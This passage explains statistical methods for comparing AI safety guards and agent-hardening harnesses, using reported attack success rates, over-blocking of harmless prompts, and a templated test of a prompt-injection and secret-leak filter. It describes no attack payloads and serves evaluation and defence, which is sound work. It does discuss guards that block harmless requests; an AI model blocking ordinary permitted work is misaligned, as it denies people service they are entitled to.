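Readers often compare two guards by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. A lack of overlap is good evidence of a difference, but the intervals can overlap noticeably even when the difference is significant, so overlap doesn't show that the guards are equal. When two independent rates have intervals of equal width that just touch, p is already about 0.006.

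This discrepancy is wider when the guards run on the same cases and share many of their errors, because the separate intervals don't account for the shared errors. In finance, GLM-5's attack success rate has an interval of 13.4% to 32.4% without the harness and 4.9% to 19.2% with it. The intervals overlap by almost six points, but the paired p-value is 0.039. For Sonnet 4.6 in the file system, the intervals overlap only between 4.9% and 5.2%, and the p-value is 0.016.

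A paired test can also settle Choi and colleagues' comparison of Membrane with and without its memory. Membrane blocked about 23 of the 250 XSTest prompts with the memory and about 40 without it, and the corrected intervals overlapped slightly. If every prompt blocked with the memory was also blocked without it, there are 17 discordant pairs, all blocked only without the memory, and p is about 0.00002. If the two versions never blocked the same prompt, the discordant pairs split 40 to 23, and p is about 0.04. The improvement is significant at the 0.05 level either way, although the counts are rounded averages of three runs and the larger p-value is close to the threshold.

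Li and colleagues gave each agent 30 ordinary tasks per domain, with and without the harness. The intervals for the two completion rates overlap in all 15 comparisons, and they conclude that any drop is within sampling noise. But 30 tasks are too few to detect even a large drop. Qwen3.7-plus completed 26 of its 30 file-system tasks without the harness and 21 with it, a drop of 17 points. The lowest possible p-value for a net loss of five tasks is 0.063, which occurs when the results with and without the harness differ on exactly five tasks. This was the largest loss in the 15 comparisons, and a smaller loss could not be significant either, so none of the comparisons could have shown a significant drop even if the harness caused one.

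### When a result is not significant

A p-value above 0.05 can mean that the guards are equally good or that the test was too small to detect a difference. Khan and L give an example of the latter, comparing a fine-tuned version of Laya with gemma4-31b, a much larger general model. On 58 support tickets, gemma4-31b was right 96.6% of the time and Laya 89.7% (p = 0.22). On 224 questions of mixed types, the scores were 97.3% and 91.1% (p = 0.004). The gap was slightly larger on the tickets, but only the gap on the 224 questions was significant.

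The p-value of 0.22 and the four-ticket difference are consistent with only one split: five discordant pairs favoring the larger model and one favoring the smaller. With that split, the 95% interval for the larger model's lead runs from about −1 to 15 points. The data are compatible with both no difference and a very large one, so it would be wrong to report that the two models "performed equally".

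Before running a test, a tester can estimate the smallest difference that it would probably detect. Khan and L use this formula, for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 0.05 level:

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(d / n)

Here d is the share of cases on which the guards disagree. For the 58 tickets, d is 6/58 and the result is about 12 points. For Chen's 607 prompts, d is 27/607 and the result is 2.4 points, which is less than the 3.5 points that COGNIT-Guard gained. If two guards disagree as often as they did on Chen's prompts, detecting a one-point difference would take about 3,500 cases.

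To show that two guards are about equally good, a tester must choose a margin in advance, such as two points, and show that the whole interval for the difference lies within it. This usually takes far more cases than finding a large difference.

In some comparisons, the agent resists nearly every attack without the harness, which leaves almost no improvement to detect. For Sonnet 4.6 in telecoms, one of the 70 attacks succeeded without the harness and a different one succeeded with it. Harder attacks would be more useful there than more attacks of the same kind.

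### Templated cases and very large statistics

A small test can miss a real difference between two guards, but with generated cases a test can reach almost any level of significance. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (Metere, 2026) compares OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs a personal agent and sends its messages, with two hardened versions that Metere developed. A script filled in templates for harmless messages and four kinds of attack, including prompt injections and messages that leak passwords or keys. The templates for message-content attacks produce the same patterns that the hardened versions search for. OpenClaw has no such filter and blocked nothing. The open-source hardened version blocked every attack and no harmless messages.

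With c = 0, the corrected χ² is (b − 1)²/b, which is almost equal to b. It therefore measures little more than how many attacks the script produced:

| Templated samples | Attacks (b) | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 800 | about 798 |
| 80,000 | 40,000 | about 39,998 |

The second test has a statistic 50 times as large because the script produced 50 times as many attacks. The extra attacks add no information about the filter, which had already caught every attack in the first test. McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, and thousands of variants of a few templates violate that assumption.

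Another comparison in the same test gave a χ² of about 38,000, nearly as large as the one for catching every attack, but only because the script ran so fast. The commercial hardened version includes a monitor that reacts to unusual activity. The script sent about 250 messages a second, so the monitor blocked 37,787 of the 40,000 harmless ones. Metere considers the monitor's behaviour correct but the speed unrealistic.

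Metere calls the templated result "a coverage claim", meaning that the filter catches the patterns its developer built it to catch. To test whether it generalises to attacks its developer didn't anticipate, he had ten language models write attacks, and he reports that the hardened versions again blocked 100%.

This second result is weaker than it looks. Some of the models refused to write attacks, so Metere counted a message as an attack only if the filter blocked it or it matched a fixed list of patterns. That list includes everything the filter searches for and some looser variants. An attack that meets neither condition is left out of the recall calculation instead of counting as a miss. When Metere added patterns for leaked secrets to the filter and ran the test again, the filter blocked 61 of one model's 100 messages, up from 38, but the reported recall was 100% both times.

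Chen's comparison also uses test prompts from the same collection as the training prompts, and the paper presents these 607 prompts under "In-Domain Benchmarks". Chen removed only the 28 test prompts that exactly matched training prompts. Given the p of 0.00005, COGNIT-Guard would probably also beat the word-frequency classifier on more prompts from this collection.

Chen then tested both on 2,100 questions from SafetyBench-ZH, a general Chinese safety benchmark. The recall figures for this benchmark are calculated from the published accuracy and false positive rate.

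| | Accuracy, own collection | Accuracy, SafetyBench-ZH | FPR, SafetyBench-ZH | Recall, SafetyBench-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGNIT-Guard | 98.8% | 56.8% | 27.0% | 24% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 95.4% | 53.3% | 38.0% | 36% |
| Allowing everything | 39.2% | 67.0% | 0% | 0% |

COGNIT-Guard is 3.5 points more accurate than the other classifier on both sets. On its own collection, it made fewer errors of both kinds. On SafetyBench-ZH, it blocked fewer harmless questions but also caught fewer harmful ones, and its balanced accuracy was 0.49, the same as the other classifier's and no better than guessing. It leads in accuracy there only because two-thirds of the questions are harmless, and a guard that allowed everything would have scored higher. SafetyBench-ZH consists of multiple-choice questions that Chen converted into safe-or-unsafe decisions, so it is an awkward test for a guard.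 Mixing 458 other examples into the training data raised COGNIT-Guard's accuracy on it to 65.1%, still below the score for allowing everything.
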